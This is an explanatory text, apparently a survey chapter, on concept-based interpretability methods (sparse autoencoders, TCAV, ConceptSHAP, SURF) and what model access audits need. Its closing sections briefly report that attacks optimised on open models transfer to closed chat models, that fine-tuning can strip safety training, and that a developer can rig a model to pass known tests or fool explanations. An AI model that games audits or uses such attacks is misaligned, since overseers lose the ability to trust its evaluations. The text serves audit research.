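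There can be 100,000 features, too many for a person to read through, so researchers usually collect the inputs on which a feature has its highest values and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) points out that thousands of candidates make even automatic labelling harder. The descriptions can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

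Training an SAE doesn't produce importance scores, so the user has to compute them separately. If *h* is the rest of the network and *d*ᵢ is feature *i*'s direction, removing the feature changes the output by

*h*(*a*) − *h*(*a* − *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) ≈ *z*ᵢ (∇*h*(*a*) · *d*ᵢ)

The left side takes an extra run of *h* for each feature. The right side estimates it with one gradient calculation for all the features. This estimate is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity multiplied by the amount of the concept in the input, so a feature that is absent gets zero. For the combined feature in "not good film", it gives the net effect of −0.2. For a language model, *h* might be the logit of a particular next word, or the difference between the logits of two candidate words.

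### How much the concepts recover

Ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still explain little of what a model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore score a whole set of concepts by its completeness. They reduce each input to numbers that measure how closely its parts match each concept, and train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those numbers alone. They then pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original model:

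completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance)

In one test, Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a film-review classifier that was 90% accurate. The concepts had a completeness of 0.97, meaning that they preserved 97% of the classifier's accuracy above chance. Chance was 50%, so the classifier would still be about 89% accurate using only those four concepts.

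Completeness is a property of a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, predicting the output from all but one of them is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts by maximising completeness directly, with extra terms that keep each concept close to its best-matching examples and different concepts apart. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. For each method, eight people looked at examples of five extracted concepts. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of three with ACE. The test suited the new method, because the number of concepts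 was set correctly from the start and the labels depended only on those five shapes.

Directions that mean nothing to people can still get a high completeness score, because any set that spans the whole activation space keeps nearly all the information in it. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues' rebuilding network also has 500 hidden units. Kumar and Ahuja object that readers can't do such a computation in their heads and so may still not see how the concepts lead to the output.

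Training that network also takes time. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* proves that for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no model, the accuracy in the formula can be calculated from simple counts. Suppose a concept is present in half the inputs, and the model answers "yes" to 90% of inputs with it and 20% of those without it. Guessing "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second matches the model 85% of the time, and no rebuilding network could do better.

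### Dividing the credit

ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides a set's completeness among its concepts. It uses Shapley values, as Kernel SHAP does for words. If η is completeness and there are *m* concepts, concept *i* receives

*s*ᵢ = Σ [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! |*S*|! / *m*!] × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in it. The result is the average gain in completeness from adding concept *i*, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the odd-number example with two concepts, each adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets 0.5. To find which concepts matter for one class, Yeh and colleagues compute completeness on that class's inputs only.

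ConceptSHAP splits credit between duplicate concepts. If two near-identical sea concepts each have a completeness of 0.8 alone and still 0.8 together, each gets 0.4. A user may then underrate the sea because its credit is split. TCAV would give both concepts a high score, which overstates how much they explain together.

Calculating the scores exactly requires the completeness of every subset of the concepts. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but the 53 that Yeh and colleagues extracted from an animal classifier have about nine quadrillion, so in practice a user has to estimate the scores from a sample of subsets.

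For the film-review classifier, Yeh and colleagues added a second check that only requires querying the model. They appended five phrases typical of a concept to every test review and recorded the average output, which had been 0.516 without the phrases.

| Concept | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
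| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The outputs moved in the expected directions, but the two measures rank the negative concepts differently. Concept 1 lowers the output far more, while concept 2 has a higher ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps to detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. ConceptSHAP scores a concept by the correct answers it adds, not by how far it moves an output. The four published scores should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but they add up to 0.901.

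### Sparse features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to concepts that a language model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect than the raw activations do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing SAE features with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labeled activations, like those that produce a CAV. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token. They reported that their core results also held on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

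Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probe selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two answers, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. For most tests, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and checked whether adding SAE probes to those methods improved the test result.

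Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered average performance with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them also gave no average gain with small training sets or unbalanced classes, where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help. SAE probes did not beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, either.

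SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature achieved an AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99 on English texts. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was inactive on the French phrase. A reader of its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

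The choice of baseline explains some of the more favourable results elsewhere. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each SAE feature's highest value across all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probe still used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary probe combine information from all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

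Later work raises doubts about using such tests to show that an SAE has found real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose core parts stayed at their random starting values. For some designs, the best single feature detected concepts about as accurately in the partly random version. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) addresses the related problem that retraining with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Its alternative, ConSDL, gives more consistent dictionaries and performs close to the strongest SAEs on the same 113 tasks when a probe may use only one or five features.

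An SAE can be useful for discovering concepts even when a probe outperforms it, since the probe's user must already have a concept and labels for it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this distinction for a physics model, where a probe that combined all 256 activations predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the paper's tests for that task. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap on images. A supervised linear classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.998, against 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features, though the paper notes that the two did not have equal supervision. Both results suggest that an SAE's features can omit information that is easy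 to read from the activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues also studied discovery, using a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the tokens with the highest output were also mostly punctuation. They could therefore have found the same shortcut with the probe, without naming it in advance.

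Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from a grammar dataset, and the majority of the models disagreed with the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the SAE feature must have done worse on the rest. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

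SAEs still offer a list of separate features, often with public descriptions, whereas a probe gives one direction for the whole task. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this an advantage in principle. They also caution that probing is only an indirect test of usefulness, because even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve little on logistic regression.

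## How concept explanations fail and how to check them

When a linear probe finds Italian subjects in a language model's activations, it shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it when choosing the next word. Explanations built on CAVs have the same weakness, and a CAV can also represent something other than the concept it is named after.

### What a layer contains and what the output uses

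A network can carry information that its output never uses. Suppose the invented sentiment model had a third hidden unit that was 1 whenever "film" was present, and the output gave that unit a weight of zero. A linear classifier trained on the activations would detect "film" perfectly, even though that word never changes the score. Schnoor and colleagues therefore use the classifier's accuracy in *α-TCAV* to judge whether the network encodes a concept, and conceptual sensitivity to judge whether the network's prediction depends on it.

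The sensitivity for "film" would be zero because this derivative, unlike the classifier's accuracy, takes the rest of the network into account. But a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 2 − *c*), where *c* is the amount of a concept, and an input has *c* = 3. The unit outputs 0 and would still output 0 if *c* changed slightly, so the sensitivity is zero, even though removing the concept completely would raise the output to 2.

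An intervention can detect this by removing the concept from the activations and running the rest of the network. The calculation is the same as for removing a sparse autoencoder's feature, but with the CAV as the direction. The result is in the units of the output, so it also gives the size of the effect, which a TCAV score does not.

Kumar and Ahuja consider tests based on deleting concepts unreliable and don't use them, for two reasons. First, nobody knows which value means that a concept is absent, and setting the value to zero may leave some of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that a real input produces, and the network can behave unpredictably on them, as it can on LIME's blanked photographs.

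A user can reduce both problems by setting the concept to its average level in real counterexamples instead of to zero, and by checking that the altered activations stay within the range that real inputs produce. As a baseline, she can shift the activations by the same amount along random directions. Even then, the intervention tests a direction, so its result applies to the concept only if that direction represents the concept.

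### CAVs from meaningless or difficult examples

Training produces a CAV even when the concept examples have nothing in common. Signs of this problem are held-out accuracy close to chance and a TCAV score that fails Kim and colleagues' significance test.

Accuracy can mislead if the groups differ in size, as Schnoor and colleagues warn. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 random ones, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. The held-out groups should be the same size, or the user should average the two groups' accuracies. Retraining on shuffled labels shows what accuracy to expect from a classifier with nothing to learn.

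Some concepts are also much easier to detect than others. In the skin-lesion study by Nicolson and colleagues, classifiers for three possible confounders (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture) were right 80–90% of the time. Classifiers for the clinical features were much less accurate, perhaps because those features are visually more complex. Comparing the TCAV score of a ruler with that of a clinical feature would therefore mean comparing a well-estimated direction with a poorly estimated one. Reporting each classifier's accuracy next to its TCAV score lets users see this difference.

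### Variation with the random counterexamples

Two people with the same striped photographs will get different CAVs if they draw different random photographs as counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how fast this variation shrinks. They kept the concept examples fixed, let the number *N* of random examples grow, and obtained the CAV by logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. If β_N is the CAV from *N* random examples and β₀ is its limit, they prove that

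√*N* (β_N − β₀) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ

The paper defines a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. Under a further technical assumption, this variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The proof requires that random examples lie in every direction from the average concept example in activation space, which the paper describes as a weak condition.

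An input's conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient, so its variance falls at the same rate as the CAV's. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all. If a tenth of the zebra photographs have sensitivities that converge to exactly zero, and those sensitivities change sign together, the score can change by 0.1 between runs whether *N* is 100 or 100,000. Averaging over *s* independent runs helps, because the variance of the average is proportional to 1/*s*.

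Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions on three kinds of data:

- **Images:** a ResNet50 classifier, with the concepts "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged".
- **Tables:** a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with the concepts "male" and "female".
- **Text:** a classifier of film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.

For each value of *N*, up to about 300, they trained ten CAVs and measured how much these varied, then repeated the procedure several times. They report that the variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/*N* on all three kinds of data. The variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly flat, either from the start or after a short decline.

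In the image experiments, the variance with logistic regression rose at first and began to fall only after about 200 random images. The curve fitted for one layer was 7.71/*N* + 0.0999. At *N* = 290 the first term is only 0.027, so about four-fifths of the fitted variance would remain however many images the user added. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns large *N* and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. But they mean that users can't count on the 1/*N* rate with the numbers of images they usually collect.

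The paper recommends several runs with a modest number of random examples in each to get a stable TCAV score. A stable CAV matters more to someone who wants to use the direction to correct a model's bias, and for that the paper recommends more examples per run.

The first recommendation conflicts with the advice in *α-TCAV* to train a single CAV on all the examples. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Wenkmann and Garreau look at how much the score varies between repetitions. Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the average score is from the one that a CAV without noise would give. Small runs pull the average towards 0.5, so their scores can vary little and still understate the concept's influence. Under Schnoor and colleagues' assumptions, a version of α-TCAV uses one CAV to get the same average as the split runs, with about a third less variance.

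With any procedure, the user can retrain the CAVs with new random sets and report their cosine similarity and the spread of the scores. If doubling *N* makes the CAVs more similar but leaves the scores just as scattered, the problem is the inputs near zero.

Redrawing photographs from one pool cannot show how much the result depends on the pool. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues describe the choice of non-concept examples as rather arbitrary and show how someone could exploit it. The attacker chooses whether each class's score should go up or down, then optimises the CAV to change the signs of as many sensitivities as possible. Schnoor and colleagues used this attack to shift the sensitivities of three classes in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. This is a worst case, because the attack works on activations, and an attacker would still need to find inputs that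 produce them. But anyone who receives a TCAV score from a party with an interest in the result should ask to see the non-concept examples and repeat the test with a different set.

### Disagreement between layers

A user usually wants to know how the model treats a concept, but a CAV belongs to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether CAVs at two layers have the same effect. If *f* is the part of the network between the layers, the CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent when, for every input,

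*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

In other words, shifting the earlier activations and running the network forward gives the same result as shifting the later activations directly. They prove that, for a smooth *f*, this is possible only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of *v*₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

They then measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. The two layers' CAVs matched better than random directions did, but not exactly. Even the best match they found in the later layer left some error. They suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of the same concept.

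A concept's scores can also disagree between layers. For some of their tests, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they controlled each object's shape, colour and texture and how these determined the class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In the ResNet-50, accuracy for "striped" was above 96% at every layer tested, yet the scores at the penultimate layer suggested that stripes raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", while those at earlier layers suggested no influence.

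To see how common this is, they gave each pair of a concept and a class a consistency score:

consistency = |2(*p* − 0.5)|

where *p* is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. If all layers agree the score is 1, if three out of four agree it is 0.5, and if they split evenly it is 0. The mean was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. But 23% of cases on Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, so someone who tests a single layer has a fair chance of reporting a result that another layer would contradict.

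A concept's score can differ between layers because each layer's score measures something slightly different. This can be checked by computing the score at several layers and reporting all the results. Taking a majority vote would hide any disagreement without explaining it.

### CAVs that overlap

If two concepts often occur together, their CAVs may point in similar directions, and a score for one will include some of the other's effect. Suppose a class's output depends only on triangles, with a constant gradient of length 1 along the triangle CAV. If the CAV for "red" has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the triangle CAV, the sensitivity to red is 0.1 for every input. The TCAV score for "red" is then 1, the same as for "triangle", because TCAV measures the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity, regardless of its size.

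Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and produced it deliberately. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The average cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third it was nearly as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

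They then computed scores for "striped triangles", a class that depends only on stripes and shape. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so they considered it unlikely that the network used the colour, and attributed the high score for "red" to the overlap between the CAVs.

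That inference is weaker than it looks, because every red object in this version was a triangle. A network could therefore treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of other colours. Recolouring some of the objects and comparing the network's outputs would show which explanation is right.

Overlap can also be negative. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs of different colours often pointed partly away from each other. A shift towards "red" was therefore also a shift away from "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" might partly mean that the class is rarely blue.

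Computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs reveals both kinds of overlap. The user needs several CAVs for each concept, because the similarity between CAVs for the same concept gives a baseline for judging the other values. She should also check that expected similarities appear, and that CAVs for contrasting concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks in a skin lesion, point in clearly different directions. Nicolson and colleagues concluded from their skin-lesion test that entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable. A relative CAV can separate two concepts, but only if the user can find examples of one without the other.

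### Position in the image

In an image network, a CAV has separate entries for each position in the grid of activations, such as the 49 positions in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. If the stripes in the example photographs are mostly on the left, the CAV will represent stripes on the left.

Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by putting the CAV's entries back into the grid and calculating the length of the part at each position:

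spatial norm at a position = √(sum of the squares of the CAV's entries there)

A position where the CAV's norm is near zero contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity, whatever the gradient is. When the concept appeared in varied positions across the examples, the norms averaged over many CAVs were roughly even. When it appeared only on one side, at the edges or in the middle, the norms were higher there.

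This dependence can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The scores correctly showed that the network's response depended on where the objects were. Someone who wants a CAV for a concept regardless of position should vary the concept's position in the examples, for instance by adding mirror images, and then check that the map of norms is even. This map is not available for transformers, but preliminary evidence suggests that their CAVs can depend on position too.

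### Dependence on the concept dataset

A user's photographs represent a concept only as well as their source does. Nicolson and colleagues, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues among others, say that concept-based methods are sensitive to which dataset of examples is used. Collecting more random counterexamples doesn't reduce this sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed, so the variance they analyze excludes any change from using different ones. They note that Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 examples for a typical concept.

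The user can estimate part of this variation by resampling her examples with replacement and retraining the CAV each time. This shows whether a few examples determine the result, but every sample still comes from the same source. A second, separately gathered collection is a better test. If striped fabrics and striped animals give different CAVs and scores, reporting them as two concepts is more informative than averaging the results.

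Like the examples, the list of concepts can be biased. Kumar and Ahuja point out that any fixed list may miss important parts of what the model computes. None of the checks above would reveal this, because they test one concept at a time. Detecting it requires measuring how much of the output all the concepts explain together.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja test automatically extracted concepts in the way that one can test LIME's surrogate, by comparing predicted outputs with the model's. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), uses the explanation itself as a small model:

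predicted logit of class *i* = Σ α_{i,k} × *p*_{i,k}

Here *p*_{i,k} is the amount of concept *k* in the input, and α_{i,k} is the importance the explanation gives the concept for class *i*. One can add the model's own constant for each class and compare the result with the real output.

They apply this only to the final layer, where the model is a weighted sum. The logit for class *i*, whose weights are *w*ᵢ, is the activation along the direction *w*ᵢ/‖*w*ᵢ‖, multiplied by the length ‖*w*ᵢ‖, plus a constant. An explanation that, for each class, uses this direction as the only concept and this length as its importance reproduces the output exactly, so a perfect result is possible.

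SURF reports two errors. The first is the average absolute error over all the logits. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the surrogate's probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 0.2 on the second means the surrogate puts a fifth of the total probability on different classes than the model does. Both errors cover all the classes because a surrogate can match the model's top class and still be badly wrong about the others.

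Before SURF was used, it and two older measures were tested to see whether they gave bad explanations worse scores. The test used a ResNet-50 trained to classify the objects in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs, and three explanations: a perfect one, one with the right directions but random importances, and one with random directions and importances. SURF's probability error was 0 for the first, 0.862 for the second and 0.883 for the third.

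ICE, like CRAFT, extracts concepts by factorising activations. Its measure gave the first two explanations identical perfect results because it ignores how important each concept is. The measure based on Yeh and colleagues' completeness did worse. With its usual training, its surrogate matched the model's top class for 9% of the images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the completely random one. The surrogate learns about a million parameters, so its accuracy doesn't depend only on the explanation.

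Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven extraction methods, each with five concepts per class. Four were ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and a sparse autoencoder. The other three were CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition; MCD, which represents each concept by several directions together; and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that finds its concepts in image segments. The last row of the table below repeats the result for the random explanation.

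| Method | Average logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had barely lower probability error than the random explanation, and CDISCO had a higher error. ICE almost always found the right top class but misplaced more than 60% of the probability. Results were mixed on other tasks too. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD's surrogate got 97% of the attributes right and the sparse autoencoder's got 82%. Three of the other four methods were at or below chance. On a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate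 was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

Extracting more concepts did not reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains levelled off. Users of those two methods can use the point where the gains level off to choose how many concepts to extract.

The paper concludes that none of the methods is faithful. Part of the reason may be that SURF's surrogate adds up contributions using the importances as weights, which some of them were not designed for. CRAFT's Sobol indices have no sign. In the running example they are 0.31 for praise and 0.69 for negated praise, so using them as weights would score "not good film" at 1 and "good film" at 0.31, the reverse of the model's order. ICE uses TCAV scores, which don't measure the size of a concept's effect. But Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances for MCD and HU-MCD directly from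 the model's final weights, which suits this kind of surrogate.

A poor result can therefore mean that a method found the wrong concepts, or that it found useful ones but gave them importances that don't add up to an output. The test is meant to measure whether a reader can get the model's answer by combining the displayed numbers, and in either case the reader can't.

SURF's errors are not comparable with LIME's local fidelity, even though the principle is the same. LIME fits its weights to the model's outputs around one input, while SURF tests the explanation on a whole test set without fitting anything, which is a much harder test. SURF also doesn't apply to intermediate layers, where TCAV is often used and the path from concepts to output is not linear.

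### Auditing concept scores by masking the image

Some systems output concept scores directly, such as a confidence score for whether a retinal photograph contains a lesion. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits such systems with a method similar to LIME, without reading activations. It masks parts of the photograph, records how each concept's score changes, and fits a surrogate model that predicts the change from which parts were masked.

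The researchers tested two systems on 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets. The first was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the second was a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt. Both were tested on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 combinations of them.

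Their surrogate was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and so can represent regions that matter only in combination. Its *R*² was 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model, compared with 0.53 and 0.33 for a linear surrogate with LIME's usual kind of weighting. But hundreds of trees are harder to read than seven weights. With only 50 masks for each photograph, such a flexible surrogate can also memorise some of the data, so an *R*² from masks it wasn't fitted to would be more convincing.

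One test that doesn't depend on the surrogate measured the correlation between how heavily each mask affected a concept's region and how far the concept's score moved. For the vision-language model, the correlation for blood vessels was 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets and statistically significant on each. For lesions, it was only 0.18 to 0.45 and not significant on any. MedSAM's correlations for lesions were higher, at 0.41 to 0.62, but only two of the four were significant.

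Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much the explanations from before and after overlapped, with 1 meaning no change. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc barely changed with the date, overlapping by 0.96 or more, but those for vessels fell to between 0.25 and 0.43 with the logo. The vision-language model's lesion explanations overlapped by 0.98 or more with the date. This stability is little reassurance, because the model's lesion scores had changed only slightly when lesions were masked, and an explanation that hardly responds to the image will also be stable.

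The audit blacks out regions of an image to show which ones affect a system's score for "lesion". As with LIME, the results are open to doubt because the altered images may be unrealistic. The audit doesn't show whether a diagnosis depends on that score, because neither system in the study made a diagnosis.

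## What access each method needs, and methods that mix the two

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model as an online service may receive only one label per photograph. It can still run a version of LIME, but it can't compute a TCAV score because it can't read the model's activations. The company that trained the model can read all its activations and change its weights.

### Levels of access

In the table below, access increases from top to bottom.

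| What the user can get | What becomes possible | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or text only | LIME on yes-or-no outputs, Anchors | a way to alter the input |
| Class probabilities | LIME and Kernel SHAP as designed, UnCLE | training statistics for tables; for UnCLE, other models that find and change concepts |
| Activations | CAVs, clusters, matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders | concept examples and counterexamples, or a large unlabelled collection |
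| Gradients | conceptual sensitivity, TCAV scores, integrated gradients | inputs from the class; a baseline for integrated gradients |
| Editing activations | removing a concept and rerunning the network, CRAFT's Sobol indices, completeness | a value that stands for the concept's absence |
| Weights | all of the above without the owner's help, and fine-tuning | hardware that can run the model |

A user who can edit activations but gets no gradients can still estimate conceptual sensitivity by moving the activations slightly along the CAV and rerunning the rest of the network. In the running example, raising *h*₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the score of "not good film" from 0.3 to 0.34, which gives a sensitivity to praise of 0.4. This takes an extra run for each concept and input, whereas one gradient per input is enough for every concept. A user who can only read activations can check whether a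 layer encodes a concept, but not whether the output depends on it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's workings, including the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words. Image classifiers ordinarily output probabilities, but a chat model's provider may withhold them, which leaves standard LIME with no number to fit. According to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of leading closed models had, as of early 2024, worked mainly with queries and limited documentation. The levels of access don't always come in order. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

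Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has every kind of access listed in the table, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues could run their probing tests on Gemma and Llama models. The resulting CAVs and dictionaries are no use on a closed model, because each describes one layer of one network. Attacks transfer better from open models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were made by optimising an input against an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

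### When a model returns only a label or text

LIME can treat a label as a number, 1 if the model returns it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the invented sentiment model reported only "favourable" for scores above 0.5, "neutral" for exactly 0.5 and "unfavourable" below that. Of the eight texts, only the two with both "not" and "good" are labelled "unfavourable". If all eight texts are weighted equally, the explanation for that label gives 0.5 to "not", 0.5 to "good" and 0 to "film".

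"Good" now counts towards "unfavourable", although the surrogate fitted to the scores gave it a small favourable weight of 0.1. The label doesn't reflect the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 that "good" causes on its own, because neither score is unfavourable. For this text the new sign is more useful, since deleting "good" does remove the label. But a long review with twenty complaints might stay "unfavourable" in every altered copy, and all the weights would then be zero.

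With a language model, the simplest approach is to ask a question that has a fixed set of answers. When *Beyond Attribution* tested UnCLE on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, it used 250 questions with yes-or-no answers. If the model picks its answers partly at random, the user might think of asking about each copy several times and averaging. This wastes queries. Let *N* be the total number of queries, *r* the number of times the user asks about each copy, *s*² the variance that the surrogate misses, and *v* the variance due to the random answers. The variance of a LIME weight is then proportional to

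(*s*² + *v*/*r*) / (*N*/*r*) = (*r* *s*² + *v*) / *N*

This is smallest when *r* is 1, so 5,000 different copies are better than 1,000 copies with five answers each. Repeats make sense only when the text is so short that the user runs out of different copies.

When a model answers in free text, the user also has to turn each answer into a number for LIME. The user can check whether the answer makes a particular claim, or measure how similar it is to the answer for the original input. LIME's weights then depend on the chosen method as well as on the model. For example, "The film is good" and "The film is not good" share nearly all their words, so a measure based on shared words would rate them as similar even though the second contradicts the first.

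### What each explanation costs

The LIME package's text sampler keeps about half the words on average, so explaining a 500-token text with 5,000 copies takes about 5,000 × 250 = 1.25 million input tokens, which cost $2.50 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. A 200-token instruction sent with every copy adds another million input tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also adds output tokens, which providers usually charge more for.

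One LIME explanation is affordable, but checking its stability or extending the method to many texts costs much more. Ten runs with different random seeds take 12.5 million tokens, or $25. Submodular pick with its default of 1,000 texts takes 1.25 billion tokens, or $2,500, not including stability checks on the individual explanations.

Concept methods require most of their work at the start. Suppose a user has 60 photographs for each of ten concepts, a pool of 1,000 random photographs and 1,000 photographs of zebras. The network processes the 1,600 concept and random photographs once, and the stored activations can be reused for every CAV, even with 500 runs per concept. Each zebra photograph then needs one gradient calculation, and its sensitivity to each concept is a dot product with that gradient. This takes 2,600 passes through the network, 1,000 of them with gradients. Explaining the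 same 1,000 zebra photographs with LIME, at the default of 1,000 copies each, would take a million passes.

The comparison leaves out people's time. Someone has to collect the 600 concept photographs, and a subtle medical feature may require a specialist. The user also has to retrain the CAVs whenever the owner updates the model, but can run the same LIME script on the new version.

### Whether queries are enough for an audit

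Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system cannot examine it rigorously. No finite set of queries covers all possible inputs, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that typical test sets don't trigger. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, 5,000 random queries have about a 0.5% chance of finding it. Queries also test the whole system at once, so an auditor can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

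They also consider query-based explanations unreliable, partly because a developer can rig a model to produce misleading ones. This is possible with LIME because the altered copies it makes of an input can be distinguished from ordinary inputs.

Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues give for internal access concerns attacks and fine-tuning. Auditors can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, and fine-tuning to find harmful abilities that a developer has suppressed, since a small number of examples can undo a language model's safety training. These are good reasons to give auditors more access, but they don't show that a concept activation vector (CAV) explains a decision better than LIME does. Casper and colleagues describe tools such as concept vectors as potentially powerful but imperfect.

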